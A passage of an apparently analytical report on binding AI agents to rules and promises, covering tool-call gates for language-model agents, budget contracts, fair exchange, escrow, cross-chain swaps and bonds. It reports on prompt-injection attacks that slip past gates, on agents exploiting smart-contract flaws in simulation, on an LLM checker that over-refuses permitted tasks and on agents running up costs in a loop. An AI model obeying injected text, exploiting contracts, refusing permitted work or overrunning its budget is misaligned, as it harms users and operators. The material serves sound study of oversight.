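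A gate that allows the payment is unsound, because the confirmation may never come and nobody can take the payment back. Blocking the payment makes the gate non-transparent, because it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. The runs with and without a confirmation begin in the same way, so no gate can treat them differently in time. The edit automaton handles both correctly by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray shows that allowing the gate to substitute actions leaves the class of enforceable promises unchanged.

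Adding a deadline makes the promise a safety property, but the agent may still not confirm the payment. Suppose it must confirm within its next three actions after paying. Once it has taken two other actions, the gate can block everything except the confirmation. An agent that has other things to do must then confirm before it can continue. But an agent that stops acting has broken no rule that the gate can act on, and the payment remains unconfirmed.

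It is often better to reverse the order and require confirmation before payment. "Never pay without a confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it completely. But the other party then takes on the risk, because it has to confirm before it is paid. To protect both sides, a third party has to hold the payment in escrow.

### Gates for language-model agents

Several recent systems check the actions of agents built on language models and can block them before they take effect. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests for ordinary software to do something, such as look up an order or issue a refund. The software can check each request before carrying it out, which matters because many requests have effects that nobody can undo.

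*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. A developer might specify that the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order, and that the order must belong to that customer. The system translates the rules and the calls made so far into logical formulas. Whenever the model writes a new call, a solver checks whether the run could still satisfy every rule if that call were made. If not, the system discards the call before it takes effect and has the model generate another. The system can restart from an earlier point in the call if the model gives access to its word-by-word probabilities, but with commercial models it has to prompt again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error and makes no call.

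Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 customer-service tasks in retail and 50 in air travel, with another language model playing the customer. These are the retail results:

| Model | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| GPT-5 | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |

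In a further 17 retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these runs when unprotected and in none with *Agent-C*. With Qwen3-32B, *Agent-C* increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

The figure of 100% shows little more than that the software works. Kamath and colleagues prove that any call the system lets through leaves the rules satisfiable, and the tests use the same rules that the gate enforces, so even a badly written rule would get a perfect score. The completion rates are more informative, because a gate could easily have made the agents less useful. However, a run in which the agent finishes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure here, so part of the improvement comes from agents following the rules on tasks they would otherwise have finished by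 breaking them.

*Agent-C* also accepts rules about what must happen later, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. The limit that Ray describes applies to these rules. The solver finds no violation as long as the agent could still close the file. If the model ends the session without closing it, the system can only record that the session ended in an error state with a required call missing.

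*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents *ContrAgent*, a system that uses a simpler check. Each contract consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour, both written in temporal logic. If the assumption fails, the system does not count a broken guarantee as the agent's breach. *ContrAgent* checks contracts by formula progression, which rewrites each formula after every event, so it doesn't need a solver or language model to examine the calls. In one of the paper's tests, the check took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

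They compared it with other ways of making an agent follow a procedure, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 tasks from seven areas of customer service. The tasks included both requests that the procedure permits and requests that it forbids.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
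| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| *ContrAgent* | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

All three methods come close to soundness here, but only the gate is also nearly transparent. Prompting and the second model mostly fail by refusing what the procedure allows. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the gate still blocked 98%, because its verdict does not depend on the model it supervises. The comparison favours the gate, because Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the benchmark's formal description of each procedure. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of that company's software.

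The gate is less effective against breaches that involve no forbidden call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which text inside an email or a search result is meant to take over the agent. For the model GPT-4o, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 48% to 11%. Across all 22 models in the test, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some caused harm through the agent's written reply, which the gate does not check. Because the attacks were recordings, the test can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.

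*ContrAgent* handles future duties in two ways, neither of which forces the agent to perform them. If a contract requires a particular call as the agent's next action, the gate prompts the agent for it and rejects all other calls. If the contract requires the call only eventually, such as a confirmation after each refund, the gate lets the agent continue, reminds it at the end of the session and records a failure if the call is still missing.

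### Limits on what an agent may spend

A budget suits a gate because spending never goes down, so an overrun can't be undone. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper's contracts limit an agent's running time, calls to outside services and use of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. A contract ends when the agent fulfils it, exceeds a budget or runs out of time, or when the contract is cancelled from outside. An agent may delegate work to others under separate contracts, but their budgets may not total more than its own.

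In one experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. A contract reduced their average token use per problem by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200, so the contract mainly eliminated a few runs that used far more tokens than the rest. The agents solved 53% of the problems with a contract and 60% without one. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems a real loss of that size is quite possible.

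Enforcing the budget may have contributed little to the saving. The limit was 50,000 tokens, more than fourteen times the average use under contract, so it can rarely have stopped an agent. Most of the saving probably came from allowing the agents with a contract three rounds of revision instead of six and giving them regular updates on what they had left.

In another experiment, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. The provider reports token use only when a call has finished, so the enforcer can refuse the next call but can't interrupt the current one. Like A's monitor, which detects a refusal only once the favour is gone, it acts too late to prevent the breach. The usual remedy is to reserve enough tokens for the worst case before each call. If the enforcer can cap the length of each reply, it can refuse any call that could exceed the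 remaining budget. Ye and Tan regard such caps as only approximate, and they would like providers to offer guaranteed limits and a way to cancel a call midway.

### Whose rules the gate enforces

All three systems bind an agent to its operator's rules, not to promises it has made to other agents. The operator writes the rules, decides which tool calls pass through the gate, and can switch the gate off. This works because the operator wants the rules kept. A shop, for example, loses money if its agent sends refunds to the wrong account.

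In the favour game, B's operator has the opposite interest, because B's side gets 3 instead of 1 if B refuses while A gives. Suppose the operator tells A that B runs behind a gate with the rule "never send a receipt before the file is stored". This is a safety property about the order of two tool calls, and *Agent-C* could enforce it exactly. Enforcing it would rule out the false receipts that A's monitor could not detect. But A sees only the receipts, so it can't tell whether the gate exists, whether the operator has since removed the rule, or whether B can send receipts without going through the gate.

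A could rely on the gate if A could check what software B's side is running and B's operator could not change that software during the deal. As with a monitor, this is easier than checking B itself. However, the gate can only stop B from claiming to have stored a file; it can't make B store one. To give B a reason to store the file, someone other than B's operator has to control something B wants, such as A's favour or a deposit of B's own money.

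## Escrow and smart contracts

When A and B trade favours one at a time, whoever goes first can lose 2 and get nothing back. An enforcer could hold the first favour until the second arrives, but neither agent will accept an enforcer that the other controls. They might hope to avoid needing an enforcer by ordering their messages so that neither can cheat.

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner (2003), in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements:

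- *Effectiveness*: if both parties follow the protocol and both items match their descriptions, each party ends up with the other's item.
- *Termination*: a party that follows the protocol eventually finishes, either with success or with an abort.
- *Fairness*: if somebody cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything of value.

Strict fairness is a safety property, because anyone can see the breach if an exchange ends with B holding both items and A holding neither. Termination is a liveness property. A protocol that aborts at once meets both requirements but is useless, like an enforcer that blocks everything. The effectiveness requirement excludes such a protocol.

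### Why somebody has to go first

Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot meet all three requirements by themselves. Say each agent holds a password that the other wants. The argument runs as follows:

1. The protocol has to end, so after some number of messages each agent can work out the other's password.
2. At the start neither can. One message must therefore be the first to give either agent enough. Say A sends it and B receives it.
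3. At that moment A still lacks something it needs. B stops replying and keeps both passwords.

Sending the passwords one letter at a time doesn't help, because some letter is still decisive. Agreeing to send at the same moment doesn't help either, because B can hold back its message and wait for A's. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible even when the network delivers messages on schedule, unless every party can trust some process from the start. Pagnia and Gärtner had reached a similar result in 1999 for networks with unlimited delays, by relating fair exchange to the problem of getting computers to agree on a value when one of them may crash.

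The proof covers deterministic protocols, where B can tell which message is decisive. A randomized protocol can make cheating unlikely to succeed, but it requires many extra messages and strict timing. Suppose A is sending B a file in return for a signed receipt. A secretly picks a number from 1 to 100, sends junk messages until it reaches that number, and then sends the key to the file. B must sign for each message immediately, before it has time to test what it received. To cheat, B has to withhold its signature at exactly the right message, which works one time in a hundred.

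The problem becomes easy with a trusted third party. Agents A and B both send it their items, and it checks them and passes them on. Most of the remaining difficulty is in the checking. Pagnia and colleagues describe a trustee that lets each agent supply the program for testing the other's item. A could write a test that first sends B's item to A and then reports it as defective. A simple test can instead let B cheat. If the test only looks for certain keywords, B can string those keywords together into a worthless text.

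### A third party that acts only in disputes

A trustee that handles every exchange is expensive, and all trade stops when it fails. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1998), in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, showed how to bring it in only when something goes wrong. Suppose A and B each want the other's signature on a voucher for one favour. In outline:

1. A encrypts its signature so that only the third party can open it, and sends it to B with a proof that the right signature is inside.
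2. B checks the proof and sends its own signature to A in the same form.
3. A sends its signature openly.
4. B does the same.

If both agents are honest, the third party is not involved. If B stops after step 3, A takes the encrypted signature from step 2 to the third party, which decrypts it. If A stops after step 2, B can have A's encrypted signature decrypted in the same way, but must hand over its own signature for A. If B never answers step 1, A can have the deal cancelled, after which the third party will not decrypt any signature from that deal. The third party acts on the first request it receives and keeps to that outcome for both agents.

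Earlier protocols of this kind relied on time-outs. Asokan and colleagues object that a long time-out keeps an honest party waiting, while a short one puts it at risk of being cheated. Choosing *k* for a deadline promise involves the same trade-off. In their protocol, either agent can end the exchange at any time by contacting the third party. They assume that the third party is honest and eventually answers.

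The method also needs items that a third party can either supply or take back, which Pagnia and colleagues call generatable and revocable, respectively. An encrypted signature is generatable, and a credit card payment is revocable for some weeks. Whoever holds a revocable item should send it first, since the third party can undo the transfer, and whoever holds a generatable item should wait. A stored backup is neither, so A may end up with only a signed voucher proving that B owes it storage. For A to get more than that, the third party has to hold something of value, most easily money.

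### An escrow for one favour

Suppose A pays B 2.5 for storing a file instead of returning the favour. Storage is worth 3 to A and costs B 2, so each gains 0.5. If A pays first, B can keep the 2.5 and store nothing. If B stores first, A can refuse to pay. An escrow program that holds the money has six possible states.

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A deposits 2.5 | Funded |
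| Funded | B reports that it has stored the file | Delivered |
| Funded | Round 3 ends without a report | Refunded |
| Delivered | A accepts, or two rounds pass without an objection | Released |
| Delivered | A objects | Disputed |
| Disputed | The judge rules for B | Released |
| Disputed | The judge rules for A, or five rounds pass without a ruling | Refunded |

"Released" pays the 2.5 to B, "Refunded" returns it to A, and both are final. The program then has these properties:

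- It never pays B before B has reported delivery.
- It never refunds A after A has accepted.
- It never pays out the deposit twice.
- It never holds the deposit after round 10.

All four are safety properties of a program with six states. Anyone can check every path through this program by hand before the deal, whereas checking every path through A and B is impossible if they are arbitrary programs. A's promise to pay after delivery now depends only on this program and the judge, rather than on A. If the table had no time limits, the last property would be "the deposit eventually goes to somebody", and a judge who never ruled could leave the money locked up forever.

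The escrow doesn't force B to do the job. B can let round 3 pass without storing anything, and the program will only return A's money. But the escrow makes this unprofitable, because B now gets 0 for doing nothing and 0.5 for doing the job. The escrow also can't verify B's report, so it depends on A's objection and on the judge. This brings in the usual problems with reports of outside facts.

However the contract treats silence from A, one party risks a loss. Under the rule in the table, silence releases the money, so B can report a delivery that never happened, and A loses 2.5 if it is offline for two rounds. If silence led to a refund instead, A could take the storage, say nothing, and leave B with a loss of 2. Releasing the money is probably the better default here, because A can protect itself by testing the file in time, while B has no similar defence against A's silence.

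The program can verify some deliveries without a judge. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and it is practically impossible to recover the data from the code or to find other data with the same code. A can put the hash of its file into the escrow program and offer payment for the file's return. When B sends data to the program, it computes the data's hash and pays B if the two hashes match. This works for anything small enough to send to the program, but it only confirms that B returned the file, not where the file was in the meantime.

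### Swapping assets between two ledgers

A smart contract can run this escrow, but it can read and move only what is on its own ledger. Suppose A owns a token on ledger 1 and B owns one on ledger 2, so no single contract can hold both. Each token is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to the other agent, so a swap has the same payoffs as an exchange of favours.

A user called TierNolan proposed a solution on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. According to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025), it remained mostly theoretical for four years and is now in practical use. It needs one contract on each ledger and at least four transactions. The two contracts share a hash lock, which opens only for a secret with a given hash. Each contract also has a time lock, and when that expires, the contract returns the token to its owner.

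The timing depends on an interval Δ, which must be long enough for one agent to change a ledger and the other to notice. Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, suggest about 12 hours to be safe. With that value, the swap goes like this:

1. At hour 0, A picks a secret *s* and computes its hash *h*. A locks its token in a contract on ledger 1, which will give the token to B if it receives *s* before hour 36 and will otherwise return it to A.
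2. By hour 12, B has seen A's contract. B locks its token on ledger 2 under the same *h*, for A to collect before hour 24.
3. By hour 24, A sends *s* to B's contract and receives B's token. This makes *s* public.
4. By hour 36, B has read *s* on ledger 2. B sends it to A's contract and receives A's token.

The two limits must differ because B learns the secret only when A uses it. If both contracts expired at hour 24, A could send *s* at the last moment and collect B's token. By the time B noticed, A's contract would have returned A's token as well. A would gain 3 and B would lose 2. The extra 12 hours on A's contract give B time to react.

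A must also lock its token first, because A knows the secret *s* from the start. If B locked first, A could use *s* to collect B's token without locking anything.

| Who stops | Result |
|---|---|
| B, before locking its token | A gets its token back at hour 36 |
| A, before revealing *s* | B gets its token back at hour 24, A at hour 36 |
| B, after A has revealed *s* | A ends up with both tokens |

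In the last case, B loses its token because it doesn't act in time. The same happens to an honest B whose connection fails for those 12 hours, so the protocol protects only agents that follow it on time, and B's operator needs to keep B online.

*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) extends the method to more parties. In its example, Alice pays Bob in one cryptocurrency, Bob pays Carol in bitcoin, and Carol signs her Cadillac over to Alice. Alice holds the secret, and the three contracts expire after 6Δ, 5Δ and 4Δ, so that each party who must pass the secret on has an interval of Δ to do so. Three agents could trade favours in a circle this way even if no two of them each had something the other wanted.

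Herlihy proves that a network of transfers has a protocol that is safe to follow and gives no group a reason to deviate if and only if a chain of transfers leads from every party to every other. Otherwise some group gives to the rest and gets nothing back, so it would do better to keep what it has. In more complex networks, one secret and staggered time limits are not enough, because each limit around a loop of transfers would have to be longer than the one before, which is impossible. Herlihy's general protocol therefore uses several secrets and records the path each has travelled. Clark, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps*, consider its contracts too complex for much practical use, and identify exactly which networks need only the standard hash and time locks.

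### Walking away while the other side waits

Herlihy's guarantee that no honest party ends up worse off excludes, in a footnote, the inconvenience of having assets temporarily locked up. Xue and Herlihy show that this inconvenience can be serious. If B walks away at step 2, A can't use its token for 36 hours, and if A walks away at step 3, B's token is locked up for up to 12 hours. In both cases, the party that walks away pays the other no compensation.

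B may well have a reason to leave the swap. Suppose the value of A's token to B either rises from 3 to 5 or falls to 1, with equal odds, while B is deciding. If B were bound to the swap, it would gain 1 on average. Because B can leave, it completes the swap only if the value rises, so it gains 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A expected to gain 1 but now does so only half the time. Once B has locked its token, A has the same choice. Both agents therefore do better to respond as late as they can, in case the price moves.

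In finance, B's position is called an option, and people pay for options. Xue and Herlihy apply this to swaps by having each agent deposit a premium, which goes to the other side if the depositor backs out. The obvious version fails because, if B's premium is on ledger 1 and A's token goes unclaimed, the contract there can't determine who was at fault. Either B never locked its token, or B did and A never revealed the secret, and only ledger 2 shows which happened.

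The proposed solution is to make A's premium large enough to cover B's premium as well. If the compensation is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, then B deposits 0.2 on ledger 1 and A deposits 0.3 on ledger 2.

| Who backs out | A's premium of 0.3 | B's premium of 0.2 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Returns to A | Returns to B | None |
| B, after A has locked its token | Returns to A | Goes to A | A receives 0.2 |
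| A, after B has locked its token | Goes to B | Goes to A | B receives 0.1 |

Each contract follows a rule about its own ledger, and the sums come out right without either contract knowing what happened on the other.

These premiums are meant as compensation and are too small to deter a party from leaving. If A's token falls to 1, B loses 1 by completing the swap and only 0.2 by leaving, so B still leaves. A premium above 1 would keep B in the deal, but B might not want to risk that much on A's good conduct.

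The premiums create a smaller version of the same problem, since one agent has to deposit first and the other may then disappear. Xue and Herlihy think nobody can remove this risk entirely, but agents can shrink it by protecting each premium with a smaller one deposited earlier. If two agents swap assets worth $1,000,000 each and both accept a 1% premium as cover, three rounds of premiums reduce the first deposit to (3 × 1,000,000 + 1,000,000) / 100<sup>3</sup>, or $4. One round of premiums also extends the last time limit from 36 hours to 72.

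When every party trades with every other, the premium a leading party must deposit can grow exponentially with the number of parties, though adding rounds of small premiums reduces it. Splitting a swap into many tiny ones is simpler than requiring premiums and limits what either side can lose at any moment, but it works only for assets that can be divided.

### What the ledger adds and what it assumes

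An operator can switch off the gate that supervises its agent, but no single party can switch off a smart contract. Herlihy assumes that once a contract is on the ledger, nobody, including its creator, can remove it or change its terms. The contract's code is public, so A can read what it will do before depositing anything. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) recommends such contracts as a way for AI agents to make binding commitments, partly because the alternative is usually a central mediator that may collude with one side.

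*Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes the swap between ledgers as an exchange that needs no trusted party, which is true if "party" means a company or a person. The impossibility proof still holds, but the ledger serves as the trusted party because A and B both trust it to run the contracts as written. Instead of trusting one firm, they trust the machines that maintain the ledger and the people who wrote the code.

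Among other things, they trust the ledger to include their messages in time. A contract acts only when someone sends it a message. If the ledger is congested during B's last 12 hours, B may send the secret promptly and still lose its token. A longer Δ makes this less likely but keeps everyone's assets locked for longer.

The delay may also be deliberate. Block producers, the machines that select and order the next messages in the ledger, can see messages before they take effect. Sun and colleagues describe how producers profit by inserting their own transactions just before or after someone else's. Producers can steal little from the hash-locked swap, because A's contract pays only B, no matter who sends the secret. An escrow that paid "whoever returns the file" would be much easier to steal from, since a producer could copy B's message and claim the reward. But even in the swap, A could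 offer producers a share of its gain to leave out B's message until hour 36.

Herlihy's assumption that nobody can change the terms also fails for many real contracts, whose developers keep a key that lets them replace the code. If B's operator holds that key, the escrow protects A no better than a promise from the operator would. Keeping a key is reasonable, because without one nobody can fix a mistake. A compromise is to delay every change by a few weeks, so that A can finish its deals and leave before the change takes effect.

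### When the code is wrong

The best-known mistake was in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million from the public. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million at the time. The code allowed the transfer, and nobody had the authority to reverse it. However, another rule in the contract kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. In July most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the ledger that moved the money to a refund contract. A minority kept using the original ledger, which continues as Ethereum Classic.

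So a large enough majority can overrule a contract. The victims of The DAO got their money back because the sum was enormous and the whole community was watching, so A and B shouldn't expect the same for 2.5.

Losses on this scale still happen. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite this case in a December 2025 report on whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, written as part of a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and tested ten AI models on them using simulated ledgers. Together, the models successfully attacked 207 of the contracts, taking $550 million in simulated funds.

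The models may have read about many of those attacks in training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, for $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the success rate is a better measure of typical ability than the total. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694. GPT-5's run over all the contracts cost $3,476, so the search barely covered its cost at that time.

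Models have improved quickly since then. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts that had been attacked earlier that year. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model. The sample was small, every contract in it was known to be vulnerable, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Still, the result shows that a capable model can exploit many real flaws without human help.

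*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents had to find, repair or exploit 120 flaws from 40 collections of code. Results from 8 models suggested that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. This gives some advantage to whoever searches first, and A and B can have a model search their contract before they put money in. But an unchangeable contract that holds money for years also has to withstand every model that appears in that time.

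For a small escrow, the more immediate risk comes from shared code. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that an attacker's earnings depend mainly on how much money a contract holds, and hardly at all on how complex it is. GPT-5's search cost $1,738 for each vulnerable contract it found, so nobody would run one to steal a single deposit of a few dollars. But if thousands of agents use the same template, one flaw exposes all their deposits. In one test case, GPT-5 took $1.1 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw, because Opus 4.5 attacked more of the contracts that had it.

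Short programs are the best protection available. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* notes that a hash-and-time lock doesn't need a general-purpose programming language, so it can avoid the obstacles to proving things about arbitrary programs. An escrow with six states is almost as simple, but most of the money is in contracts that do far more.

### Locked money, and favours that cannot be locked

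Even a perfect contract ties up money. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, a deposit of 2.5 that is returned after three rounds is worth 1.82 at the start. A failed deal therefore costs A 0.68, more than the 0.5 it gains when B delivers at once, so A should make the deposit only if it expects B to deliver at least 58% of the time. B could pay a premium for failing to deliver, but because A would receive it only after the three rounds, the premium would have to be about 0.93 to cover A's loss. B would then have money tied up as well.

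The capital an agent must lock up grows with the number of deals it has open. An agent with 100 escrows open at once needs 250 in deposits. In the swap between ledgers, a token that stays locked for the full 36 hours can take part in at most four swaps a week, or two if the swaps use premiums. Swaps usually finish sooner if both sides are prompt, but an agent has to plan for partners that aren't. Locking up capital favours agents that have a lot of it, and an honest new agent without any may be unable to trade.

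Many favours can't go into escrow. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a digital service usually can't be revoked, because the receiver may keep a copy. If B gives A advice and A then objects, the program can return A's money but can't make A forget the advice. Delivery also takes time and can stop halfway, leaving the receiver with part of a service that may be worthless unless complete.

Goods that lose their value quickly are even harder to handle. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a television guide for Monday that arrives on Tuesday. Only the receiver, A, knows when it arrived, so A can claim that it came too late, and neither B nor a trustee can prove otherwise. A trusted device on A's side could let A accept or decline the item before showing it, but A would have to agree to such a device.

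Monetary compensation is the usual fallback, and Pagnia and colleagues rank it below getting the item itself. It is fair only if both sides agree beforehand on what the item is worth. There is also a risk that A receives the favour late and keeps the compensation too.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes mechanisms for undoing an agent's actions, alongside devices for enforcing commitments between agents. The undo mechanisms would make some services revocable, so a company could, for instance, reverse a change to its payroll. They could not undo an email that someone has already read or recover a file that the agent deleted.

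Storage falls somewhere in between. B can store A's file today, collect the 2.5, and delete the file tomorrow. A can instead pay in instalments, with the escrow releasing a small part of the price each time B passes a test on a randomly chosen piece of the file. This limits both the unearned money B holds and the unpaid storage A can exploit. But refunding the last instalment wouldn't cover A's loss if the file disappears just before A needs it, because by then the file may be worth far more to A than the whole price of storing it.

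## How large a bond must be, and who does the checking

If a refund from escrow would not cover A's loss, B can back its promise with a bond, an asset that B posts in advance and loses if someone establishes a breach. The favour stays outside the contract, so a bond can also cover services that nobody can hold or take back. The bond keeps B to its promise only if it is large enough and somebody checks what B does.

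### A bond for one favour

Refusing saves B the 2 that a favour costs, whatever A does. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that someone notices the refusal, proves it and acts on it in time. By refusing, B expects to lose *q* × bond, so honesty pays at least as well if

*q* × bond ≥ 2.

If detection is certain, a bond of 2 is enough. If *q* is 0.8, the bond must be 2.5, and if *q* is 0.5, it must be 4. This condition leaves out any future dealings that B would lose by cheating, so it is right for partners who may never meet again.

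One bond can cover many rounds if each verdict comes before the next round starts. With *q* = 0.8, a B that keeps refusing until it is caught refuses 1.25 times on average, gaining an average of 2.5 before it loses its bond of 2.5. But if verdicts come only every second round, B can refuse twice before the first verdict. It then gains 4 and loses 2.5 with probability 96%, an expected loss of 2.4. B should therefore post a separate bond for every favour that still awaits a verdict.

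### Fewer checks or a larger bond

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the economics of punishment to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. Economists then neglected the subject until Gary Becker revived it with an essay in the late 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment matters.

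Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker therefore concludes that the cheapest policy with such offenders is to convict very few and punish those few very heavily. In the favour game, A would check one favour in ten and demand a bond of 20.

Bonds undo much of this saving, because every honest agent has to post a bond, whereas only convicted offenders pay a fine. Suppose a check costs 0.3 and always exposes a refusal. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, locking up a bond for one round costs a tenth of its value.

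| Favours checked | Bond needed | Cost of checking | Cost of locking up the bond | Total cost per favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, enforcement costs more than the net gain of 1 that a favour creates. Checking about 80% of favours is best here. If the bond earned interest while it was locked up, fewer checks and a larger bond would look better.

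Setting the bond at 2.5 also assumes that a favour always costs B exactly 2. If the cost rises to 2.4, B will refuse, although the favour is still worth 3 to A. Polinsky and Shavell show that when punishment is certain, the best fine equals the harm done, not the offender's gain. People then commit the act only if they gain more than others lose. With *q* = 0.8, the equivalent bond is 3 / 0.8, or 3.75. B then does any favour that costs it less than 3. If A receives the forfeited bonds, they cover A's losses on average.

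### A bond for paid work

When A pays B for a job, money still in escrow has a similar effect to a bond, because B loses it if someone exposes a breach. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) gives a rule for contracts of this kind between software agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Sharma, an independent author, labelled it experimental and published the current version in September 2026. A reference program checks its data formats and arithmetic, but Sharma knows of nobody who exchanges messages under it, so there are no results from practice.

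Let *P* be the price, *C* the seller's cost of doing the job, and *E* the part of the price that the seller receives before anyone has checked the work. The rule follows in four steps:

1. An honest seller earns *P* − *C*.
2. A cheat delivers something worthless that cost it nothing. With probability 1 − *q* it keeps the whole price. With probability *q* it keeps only *E* and loses its bond. On average it earns *P* − *q*(*P* − *E* + bond).
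3. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if *q*(*P* − *E* + bond) ≥ *C*.
4. Only the seller knows *C*, but a rational seller doesn't accept a price below its cost. It is therefore enough that *q*(*P* − *E* + bond) ≥ *P*, which rearranges to bond ≥ *P*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*.

Sharma presents this as the classical deterrence condition and claims only the term *E* as new. The bond must grow by one unit for every unit paid out early, because the seller keeps that money whatever the verdict.

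The favour game is a special case of step 3. Suppose A pays 2.5 for storage that costs B 2, and *q* is 0.8. If the whole price stays in escrow, B needs no bond, since 0.8 × 2.5 equals B's cost of 2. If A pays everything in advance, *E* equals *P*, and B again needs a bond of 2.5.

Sharma's own example has a price of 180. The last column adds an early payment of 60.

| Detection probability | Bond if nothing is paid early | Bond if 60 is paid early |
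|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 240 |

Sharma calls a bond of 10% of the price conventional. By this rule, a bond of 18 is enough only if the buyer can count on detecting, proving and settling about 91% of breaches in time. The draft includes a contract with a bond of 18 and a declared *q* of 0.9 as a test case that software must reject.

The rule is stricter than most deals require because it sets the seller's cost equal to the price. If the job costs the seller 120, a bond of 18 is enough at any *q* above 0.61. A buyer who knows roughly what the work costs can ask for a much smaller bond than the one in the table.

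The rule is too lenient in another respect. The service that settles the contract only compares the bond with the *q* that the contract declares, and it can't verify that anyone detects that many breaches. If the contract requires a check of every delivery, *PACT* sets *q* to 1 and the required bond to zero, even though a check can miss breaches. Sharma gives the example of a test that only measures the share of correct rows in the returned data, which a seller can pass by returning one correct row out of millions. *PACT* rules out that test, but if another test misses one bad delivery in ten, *q* is 0.9 and the bond should be 20.

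### Who gets the money after a breach

*PACT* separates the money in a contract into three pools. The escrow holds the buyer's payment, the bond is the seller's collateral, and a verification fund pays for checks. The "facilitator", the service that holds all three, applies fixed rules and may not judge the work. A separate verifier judges it and must be independent of both buyer and seller. Sharma admits that nothing stops a facilitator from keeping the money, although the signed records would prove that it had.

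The contract also states when the seller gets paid:

| Release mode | When the seller gets paid | What protects the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| On verification (the default) | After the work has passed a check | The price stays in escrow until then |
| On window | After a set period without a successful objection | The price stays in escrow, but somebody has to object in time |
| Optimistic | On delivery, before any check | The bond, which must be at least as large as the early payment |
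| Unsecured | On delivery | Nothing, for the part above the bond |

An earlier version of the draft offered only optimistic release, which Sharma now considers nearly pointless when properly secured. A seller who wants 60 early has to lock up 60 more in bond, which normally costs the seller far more than it gains from being paid a little sooner.

Suppose the seller has received 60 of the 180 early, has posted a bond of 80, and fails the check after another party, the challenger, reports it. The facilitator then pays out in this order:

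1. The buyer gets back the 120 still in escrow.
2. The challenger recovers its documented costs from the verification fund.
3. The buyer gets 60 from the bond, which makes up for the early payment.
4. The challenger receives a bounty from the remaining 20.
5. Anything left goes to an outside recipient, unless the contract assigns it to the buyer.

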